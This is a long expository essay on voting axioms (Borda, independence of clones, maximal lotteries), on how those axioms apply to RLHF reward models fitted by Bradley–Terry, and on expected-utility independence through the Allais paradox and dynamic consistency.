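Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts that independence rules out spoilers but objects that it also makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly people feel. If a voter places many options between x and y, that is some evidence that she cares about the difference. The Borda count uses this evidence, because her ballot gives x a points lead over y that is one more than the number of options between them. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that lets the ranking of two options depend on how many options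 voters place between them as well.

Maskin (2025) proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies both this condition and several others that almost all voting rules in use meet. The proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates with a new axiom, and *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves another finite version. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) shows that other rules can also meet the weaker condition when there are exactly three candidates.

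In the five-voter example, this evidence is poor. The two voters who prefer b place c between b and a, and the other three place nothing between a and b, so Borda treats b's supporters as having the stronger preference. But every voter ranks c immediately below b, so c's place on a ballot depends only on how the voter ranks a and b, not on how strongly she feels. Maskin argues that his condition still rules out spoilers, but it allows c to decide this election. If c were an unrelated compromise, its place would be better evidence.

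Asking each voter to grade every option from "terrible" to "excellent" is more reliable. The group can then rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

Other options can also reveal unfairness. Suppose Ann and Bob have different baskets of fruit. To find out whether either envies the other, someone has to ask whether each would rather swap baskets, even if nobody is proposing a swap. The economist Marc Fleurbaey points out that Arrow's independence condition prevents a group from using the answers when it compares this division of the fruit with another.

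### When the menu carries information

Sen argued in 1993 that reasonable people violate contraction consistency, even though it seems hard to deny for one person with settled preferences. A polite guest would take an apple from a bowl of two, but takes nothing if only one is left. Removing an apple she wouldn't have chosen changes her choice from the other apple to nothing.

In another of his cases, an acquaintance invites a man to tea, and the man would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the man stays at home, because he learns something about his host from the extra offer.

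A defender of the condition can say that the first case describes the outcomes too coarsely, because taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. Describing outcomes more finely also made Maurice's preferences consistent, and it is just as reasonable here. In the second case, the larger menu changes what the guest believes, so the condition should apply only when the agent's information stays the same. For example, an AI agent that buys supplies can sensibly refuse a dealer's ordinary goods after learning that the dealer also sells stolen ones.

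These exceptions don't justify every menu effect. As with wording, the test is whether someone who knew how the menu came about could learn anything from the extra option. If a random process added it, the agent has no such reason to change its choice among the others.

### Clones and the plurality rule

Without independence of clones, someone can change the result by nominating near-identical copies of a proposal, and a language model can write as many of these as anyone wants.

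*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows that under the Borda count, adding enough clones of b can overturn any lead that a has over b, as long as at least one voter prefers b to a. A clone that everyone ranks just below b earns b one more point from every voter, but earns a one more point only from voters who prefer a to b. In the five-voter example, the clone c adds five points to b's score and three to a's.

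Under plurality voting, adding a near-copy of an option hurts that option by splitting its first-choice votes. If 62 voters prefer a and 38 prefer b, a wins. But if a near-copy of a enters and 34 of the 62 like it better, b wins with 38 votes to the copy's 34 and a's 28.

So it is surprising that a clone condition can single out plurality. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, proved in August that it is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and these two axioms:

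- **Consistency across electorates.** If two separate electorates have any winners in common, the combined electorate elects exactly those options.
- **Clone invariance.** Adding a copy that every voter ranks immediately below the original doesn't change the set of winners.

Peyton Young proved in 1975 that anonymity, neutrality and consistency allow only rules that award points for each place on a ballot, perhaps with further sets of points to break ties. Suppose one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, so a and b tie. Adding a copy a′ just below a makes the ballots aa′b and baa′. If the three places earn s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, a now has s₁ + s₂ and b has s₁ + s₃. The copy must not break the tie, so s₂ = s₃. Since a′ must lose to a, first place must earn more than the other two. Similar profiles with more options show that all places below first earn the same, so only first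 places count.

None of the four axioms is redundant. Goto uses a relabelled version of the five-voter example to show that Borda fails clone invariance. Borda satisfies the other three axioms.

Plurality passes this test because nobody ranks the copy first. But voters usually disagree about which of two similar options is better, and Goto also considers copies that a fixed fraction of the voters with each ranking prefer to the original. If that fraction is strictly between 0 and 1 and there can be four or more options, the only points-based rule that always keeps the same winners among the original options is the one that declares every option tied.

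Calling a rule clone-proof is therefore uninformative unless we specify how voters rank the copies. Even the full condition, which covers every way of ranking them, can't settle the choice of rule by itself. A dictatorship satisfies it, because the winner is always the dictator's favourite or one of its copies.

The full condition also has a drawback. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that two rules based on head-to-head majorities, ranked pairs and split cycle, satisfy it. But they prove that, under mild background conditions, no rule without lotteries can satisfy both it and *population-consistency*, which requires that an option chosen by two separate electorates also be chosen when they vote together. With a clone-proof rule, two regions might both elect x while the country elects y. This may be acceptable if anyone can nominate options,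 but it is less attractive when the shortlist is fixed.

### Maximal lotteries

Lotteries remove this conflict. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A *maximal lottery* gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

This means that no option beats the lottery on average. Such a lottery always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a two-player game like rock-paper-scissors. An option that beats every other option head to head wins for certain. In the five-voter example, a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so it wins whether or not c runs. In the Condorcet cycle with rankings abc, bca and cab, each option has a probability of 1/3. If a copy of b enters and everyone ranks it just below b, the copy gets probability 0 and a, b and c each keep 1/3.

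Brandl and colleagues proved that, again under background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies population-consistency and a strengthened clone condition. The stronger condition also requires clones to divide their joint probability in the same proportions as they would if they were the only candidates. In the original proof, Brandl and colleagues described electorates by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended the proof to finite numbers of voters.

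The most obvious drawback is that the method sometimes chooses at random, though only when no option beats or ties with every other. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, one option beat every other head-to-head 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with fifty. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to choosing a president by lottery, but suggest the method for coworkers who decide every day where to have lunch. It would be poorly suited to an irreversible decision, such as whether to delete an archive.

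*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that under maximal lotteries, adding a third option can raise a losing option's chance of winning from 0 to 1/3. In the Condorcet cycle, b is certain to lose to a until c enters. Maximal lotteries therefore violate constant choice ratios, and even the weaker requirement that a new option never make an old one more likely to win. They also do not depend on how strongly voters hold their preferences.

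Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) shows, although not when one option beats all the others head to head. Drawing a ballot at random removes this incentive, but it gives b a 2/5 chance in the five-voter example and some chance to an option that only one voter in a million ranks first.

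Small changes in the mix of voters can also greatly change the lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the method to compare AI models, therefore chooses the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible mixes. This protects against misjudging who the voters are, but it applies maximin to populations, so an unlikely mix of voters can determine the result.

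## Voting axioms applied to reward models

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a reward model to these judgements and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. People often disagree, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score. The fitting procedure is therefore an aggregation rule, and several researchers have tested it against the axioms for voting rules.

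### From comparisons to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the answer she prefers. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that each answer y has a reward r(y), and that annotators pick a over b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, while an answer with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a computer minimizes a *loss*, which is the sum over all comparisons of

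log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

Each term is close to 0 when the chosen answer's reward is much higher than the rejected answer's, and grows as that gap shrinks or reverses. A neural network calculates the rewards from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The last step trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, ideally, this step multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

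The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Suppose annotators pick response a over response b 60 per cent of the time. They could all slightly prefer a and sometimes misjudge, or 60 per cent of them could always prefer a while the rest always prefer b. The data are the same in both cases, so the fitted reward for a exceeds that for b by the same amount, ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This difference estimates a shared preference in the first case but reflects the result of a vote in the second.

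### The link to the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this vote is a Borda count if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the fit can give each answer any reward. They also added a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

The proof is short if we leave out that penalty. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference, which implies that

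Σ_z P(y over z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z runs over all the answers and y counts as tying with itself. The left side is y's total of observed win rates, which is its Borda score on a different scale. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

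In the five-voter example, three voters rank the options abc and two rank them bca. The fitted rewards are about 0 for a, 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c. These rewards imply that 58 per cent of people prefer b to a, although only 40 per cent do. Option b gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to c.

Many developers clean their data before fitting by replacing conflicting labels with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the method into a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Answer a would then come first.

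The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 per cent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2, but answers that include the information lose four out of five comparisons. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Bradley–Terry does recover it if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, but this example doesn't meet that condition. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

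The disagreement can be between criteria instead of people. In a dataset from Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model fitted to the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52.4 per cent of the time, one fitted to the harmlessness half 3.7 per cent, and one fitted to all the data 25.1 per cent. They then estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end, much like maximin. The better version of this method preferred the harmful answer 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent instead of 68.2.

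### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition, so Bradley–Terry does too if each answer can have its own reward. But a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so changing one answer's reward also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training only a final layer.

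They prove that fitting such a *linear* reward with Bradley–Terry, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate the Pareto condition. It can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it.

The following example adapts a construction that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduced from six answers to four in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The only features are length and accuracy, measured relative to answer c. Two-thirds of annotators value a point of accuracy twice as much as an extra word. The rest also value accuracy, but dislike an extra word three times as much as they like a point of accuracy.

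| Answer | Extra words | Extra accuracy | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 100 | 400 | −500 | 0.867 |
| b | 100 | 100 | 300 | −200 | 0.538 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers d to c, which is one word longer and one point less accurate. The majority values the point of accuracy more than the word, and the minority prefers d on both counts. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives c the higher reward. It assigns about 0.0033 to each extra word and 0.0021 to each point of accuracy, so d loses more for being shorter than it gains for being more accurate.

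The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, whose features differ by a hundred times as much. Those pairs largely determine the weights, and the disagreement keeps the weights small, because a large reward gap would add a heavy loss for whichever group disagreed with it. Ranking c above d adds only about 0.0006 to an average loss per annotator of 3.9. A linear reward can rank all four answers correctly, as the majority's own values do, but such a reward doesn't minimize the loss.

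### Restoring the Pareto condition

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a rule based on Copeland scores, which count the head-to-head majorities each answer wins. In the example, a scores three, b two, d one and c none. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward can put first without reversing a unanimous preference. It fills the remaining places in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed, and returns a, b, d, c. The rule needs the explicit ban on reversals because, as they also prove, no rule for linear rewards can satisfy the Pareto condition if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair.

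Their rule satisfies both axioms but violates *separability*, which requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it also produces that ranking for the groups combined. The Kemeny rule, which minimizes disagreements with the annotators, remains separable when restricted to linear rewards, but the restricted rule can reverse a unanimous preference. Forbidding such reversals makes it lose separability.

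A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem completely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley–Terry can still violate the Pareto condition with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width above 1 and suitably bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Any given set of answers stops being a counterexample once the model is flexible enough to give each answer its own reward. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

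Changing the data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose these differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and the annotators don't all have exactly the same values. Then the fitted linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody compared. In the example, rescaling the six differences to equal length is enough to put d above c. However, rescaling gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, which is a drawback if annotators judge tiny differences less reliably. Covering every direction may require new comparisons.

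Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with such data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it's desirable in this setting, because when two groups have different values, it requires the reward to switch completely from one group's values to the other's once the second group's share passes 50 per cent. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two.

### The cost of imposing the axioms, and how often they fail

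Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the linear reward but add a separate correction to each answer's score. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores satisfy both axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of those preferences to break the cycle, but they never drop a unanimous preference.

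The total correction measures how badly the axioms fit the features. If every required preference must hold by a margin η, the total for m answers is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, and some cases require at least half of that. Unlike the Copeland-based rule, this method doesn't assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward.

A new answer has no correction, so only the linear part can score it, and the linear part alone may violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each required preference that the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin. They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four of these statements. Each trial used 500 elections, with 768 features for each statement.

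| Linear reward | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| With the penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations do happen with real data, where Bradley–Terry reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences and more than a fifth of the other majority preferences. Both methods were fitted to these same rankings, so the figures don't show how well either would rank new statements. The figures also apply only to linear rewards on frozen features. Developers often train the features too, which gives the fit more freedom.

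The column for unanimity is more worrying than the one for majorities. The Borda count itself sometimes overrules a majority, which some people regard as a merit, but nobody defends reversing a unanimous preference. Complete agreement becomes rare as the number of annotators grows, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is worse than another on all three can then get the higher reward. This seems the most important practical case, because three principles will agree much more often than a thousand people.

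### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often gives the same answer in different wordings, so a set of comparisons can easily contain near-copies. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer b to a, 65 per cent prefer a to c, and 60 per cent prefer b to c. Against the other two answers, b wins an average of 57.5 per cent of comparisons and a wins 55 per cent. Adding three near-copies of c raises the averages to 61 per cent for a and 59 per cent for b, so a now gets the highest reward, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed.

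*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts independence of clones to reward models. Under its axiom, if a new answer is sufficiently similar to an existing one, the two must receive nearly equal rewards, and adding the new answer must barely change any other reward. This is stricter than the voting axiom in one respect, because it protects every reward and not only the winner. The Bradley–Terry model violates the reward-model axiom.

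Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, the answers are three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third corner lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third corner and its copy share the remaining 0.42. Each comparison counts in proportion to both answers' weights, so copying an answer no longer adds much to its influence.

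Procaccia and colleagues tested standard and weighted fitting on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard fitting, but hardly changed the averages under weighted fitting. The researchers designed the case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

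The weighting also requires developers to judge which answers count as duplicates, though they do this once, when they choose a similarity measure, instead of for each pair of answers. A measure based on topic might treat two opposite opinions about the same museum as near-copies, and the fit would then give each too little weight.

### Giving groups their share

Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers and 49 per cent prefer the other. Without a penalty for drifting, RLHF trains the chatbot to give the first answer every time. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a chatbot towards a maximal lottery, does the same. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this leaves almost half the population unrepresented, and that a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the outcome. They propose two axioms:

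- **Population-proportional alignment.** The probability of each answer is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the profile.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size. Only a group containing everyone can make its favourite certain.

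Choosing a randomly drawn person's favourite answer satisfies both axioms, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. If half the population ranks three answers abc and half ranks them cba, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks them bac and half cab, but a is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose probabilities that fit those shares. For example, an answer that wins only 30 per cent of its comparisons against some rival can't be the favourite of more than 30 per cent of people. The resulting method satisfies both axioms and the Pareto condition. It is also monotonic, so an answer never becomes less likely because someone ranks it higher. However, it doesn't always choose an answer that beats every other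 head to head. An adjustable version moves gradually towards choosing such an answer, but becomes less proportional as it does.

The drift penalty already makes the result less extreme in the 51–49 case. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the first answer's final probability is 51 per cent with β = 1, 60 per cent with β = 10 and 98 per cent with β = 100. Proportionality makes sense as an aim for matters of taste, such as how formal a reply should be. But if 5 per cent of annotators prefer a wrong dose of a medicine, the model should not recommend that dose 5 per cent of the time.

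| Method | Satisfies | Violates or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, a free reward for each answer | Pareto | Pairwise majority consistency, robustness to near-copies, proportionality |
| Bradley–Terry, linear rewards | – | Pareto, pairwise majority consistency |
| The same, with evenly spread comparisons of equal length | Pareto | Pairwise majority consistency |
| Copeland-based rule | Pareto, pairwise majority consistency | Separability |
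| Linear rewards with corrections | Pareto, pairwise majority consistency | Both axioms, for the linear part alone |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by similarity | Robustness to near-copies | Pairwise majority consistency |
| Population-proportional method | Pareto, monotonicity, proportionality, bounded manipulability | Always choosing an answer that beats all others |

### Answers that nobody has voted on

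Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig argued in 2024 that results about elections need reinterpreting before anyone applies them to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few answers, and the reward model must score others that the chatbot generates later. An axiom about the answers people compared may therefore not apply to the answers the chatbot ends up giving.

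In the same year, Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback, and they proposed research into which axioms suit this setting. One of their examples was independence of clones, which is relevant because a chatbot's answers may be very similar to each other. Their argument suggests that the differences Dai and Fleisig describe are a reason to adapt the axioms rather than discard them.

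Later work supports this reply. Robustness to near-copies and the Pareto result for pairs that nobody compared are both adaptations of this kind. The adaptation can matter a lot, since a rule may satisfy an axiom for exact copies but fail it for near-copies. Halpern and colleagues note that this happens with maximal lotteries. If an answer beats all the others and 50.1 per cent of people prefer a near-copy to it, the near-copy takes all of its probability, although this change is harmless because the two answers are almost the same.

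However, the adapted axioms require a numerical measure of how similar two answers are, which elections don't need. They also apply to the reward model rather than to the chatbot that users see. Suppose everyone prefers answer a to answer b, and the reward model correctly scores answer a higher by 1. If the starting model gives answer b a hundred times as often as answer a, then with β = 1 the trained chatbot still gives answer b about 37 times as often.

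## Independence over lotteries and keeping to a plan

A reward model scores every answer, but an agent also has to choose between actions with uncertain results. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit this rule if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Most of the argument since then has been about lottery independence, the axiom that maximin violates.

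### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Write αL + (1 − α)N for a lottery that leads to lottery L with probability α and to lottery N otherwise. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, state the axioms in roughly this form:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
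- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N, for every N and every α above 0.

Independence is an invariance requirement under which the choice between two options has to stay the same when the change g mixes both with the same lottery N. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes the two changes that experimenters usually use to test it. One multiplies the chances of all the prizes by the same factor, and the other replaces a prize found in both lotteries with a different prize.

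The main argument for the axiom is that N can't interact with L or M. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still prefer tea with lemon to coffee with lemon, because she drinks the lemon together with the tea or coffee. But a lottery never delivers both L and N. If the coin lands on N, her choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, she faces the original choice between L and M.

Independence also implies that *indifference curves*, which join lotteries the agent likes equally, are straight. With three prizes, we can plot each lottery as a point, with the chance of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical. If L and M lie on the same curve, mixing both with M moves L to a point on the straight line between them and leaves M where it was. Independence requires the agent to like these two points equally, so the whole segment from L to M lies on the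 curve.

If we mix L and M with a third lottery N instead, both points move the same fraction of the way towards N. The line between them gets shorter but keeps its slope, and the agent must still be indifferent between its ends. So all the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. If the worst, middle and best prizes have utilities 0, m and 1, the slope is m/(1 − m) everywhere. The agent therefore demands the same extra chance of the best prize to make up for each extra 1 per cent chance of the worst.

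### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people don't behave like this. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, gives the usual amounts. They are easiest to compare as prizes for 100 equally likely tickets, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
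| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The most common pattern is to choose a over b, and d over c. No utility function fits it. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring a to b means that u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, which simplifies to

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring d to c means that 0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, which simplifies to

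0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other. On the graph, moving from a to b or from c to d adds 1 percentage point to the chance of the worst prize and 10 to the chance of the best. If the indifference curves are parallel lines, either both moves are improvements or neither is.

The table also shows how independence relates to the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom that Leonard Savage proposed for choices without given probabilities. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Options a and b give the same outcome as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do c and d. Without that column, a is identical to c, and b is identical to d.

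People also violate the sure-thing principle when they don't know the probabilities. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". Within each pair, both bets have the same result if the ball is green, so under the principle green should not affect the choice. But the first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite.

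### How common the pattern is, and what it violates

Some apparent violations may just be noise. In one variant, people choose 3,000 dollars for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This is called the *common ratio effect*, because the probabilities in the second pair are all a quarter of those in the first. The difference in expected utility is also a quarter as large. Someone who maximizes expected utility but makes errors like those in the Bradley–Terry model could therefore choose the better option 90 per cent of the time in the first pair and only 63 per cent in the second, without her preferences changing.

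Christina McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people in 2024 to put a value on each lottery, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too. They prefer to test whether the majority choice in one pair is also the majority choice in the other. By this stricter standard, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In McGranaghan's data, both figures are 10 per cent. The effect therefore seems real for the amounts experimenters traditionally use, but it depends a good deal on those amounts.

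It's also unclear which axiom the Allais pattern violates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi that gives up completeness instead of independence. If someone can't rank two options, choosing one doesn't show that she prefers it.

Another defence is that the table leaves out regret. Someone who chooses b and draws ticket 1 knows she gave up a certain million, while someone who chooses d would probably have won nothing anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) counts what the agent would have received from the other option as part of the outcome. Even a small weight on regret then produces the Allais choices without violating independence. The same move made Maurice's preferences consistent, and it weakens the axiom in the same way.

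### From keeping to a plan to independence

Another argument for independence concerns choices made over time. Lotito presents a version from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Someone draws a ball at nine o'clock from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets a prize Q. If it is white, she chooses between a million dollars and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million. Raiffa asks whether her choice after a white ball should depend on what Q was, and whether the choice she announces at 8.55 should differ from the one she makes at 9.05.

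If she answers no to both questions, she can't make the Allais choices. When Q is a million dollars, planning to take the million is option a and planning to take the gamble is option b. When Q is nothing, the same plans are options c and d.

The argument has three premises:

- **Only live branches matter.** A choice depends only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this *consequentialism*, although it isn't the moral theory of that name.
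- **Dynamic consistency.** What the agent plans to do at a later point is what it prefers to do when it gets there.
- **Reduction.** The agent chooses between plans as it would choose between the one-off lotteries that they amount to.

Suppose an agent prefers L to M, and will face this choice with probability α and otherwise get N. If it reaches the choice, it chooses L, because N is no longer possible and only options that are still possible matter. By dynamic consistency, it also prefers to plan for L beforehand. By reduction, it then prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N, which is what independence requires.

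The economist Peter Hammond turned this reasoning into a general theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Behaviour that meets his conditions in every decision tree satisfies independence, and if it also satisfies continuity, it maximises expected utility. One of these conditions is an invariance requirement. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by the philosopher Edward McClennen, quotes Hammond as saying that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

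In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond later acknowledged that his theorem didn't deal well with events of probability zero. Expected utility gives no weight to the branch of a decision tree that follows such an event, so a sensible plan for that branch ranks no higher than a terrible one. He addressed this by allowing infinitely small probabilities.

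### Branches that did not happen

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, accepts dynamic consistency but rejects the premise that only branches that can still occur matter. Someone who violates independence cares about how the parts of a lottery fit together, so she has no reason to ignore a part just because it didn't occur. Lotito quotes him as saying that a past risk is gone in the sense of "consumed", not irrelevant. On this view, Hammond's argument assumes something very close to its conclusion.

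In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands in Abigail's favour. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only what could still happen mattered, she would have to agree, and agree again after every toss. But she can sensibly reply that Benjamin has had his chance.

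In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to argue, against John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism, that fairness can conflict with expected utility. If a coin toss decides whether Robbie or Bobbie gets a good that is equally valuable to both, heads and tails lead to equally good outcomes. A rule that depends only on outcomes must therefore rank the toss equal to giving the good directly to Robbie. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

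Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the winner's half-chance matters even after the toss. If the decision maker would accept a result for Robbie but toss again when the coin favours Bobbie, Robbie's overall chance is three-quarters and Bobbie's is one-quarter. Tossing again would therefore make the procedure unfair, so carrying out the plan is the best choice at that moment, not just obedience to an old decision.

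A defender of independence can describe the outcome as "Bobbie gets the good after a fair draw". Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this works, provided the description of the one-off choice changes in the same way. This redescription is more persuasive here than in the Allais case, because one person can owe another a fair chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend every violation in this way. In a two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn, the agent first learns that the ball isn't green and then chooses between red and black. This changes how much the agent knows about the chances, so sticking to the earlier plan would mean ignoring relevant information. Here they instead reject reduction, because an agent that expects news before it acts is in a different position from one that has to choose at once.

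*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) starts from weaker premises and derives only *betweenness*, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. The indifference curves are then straight but don't have to be parallel, so the Allais choices are possible.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the best-known recent alternative to expected utility. Her theory lets an agent give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the score is

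u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the chance of getting at least uᵢ. The function r measures the agent's attitude to risk, and r(p) = p gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the score equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the gamble.

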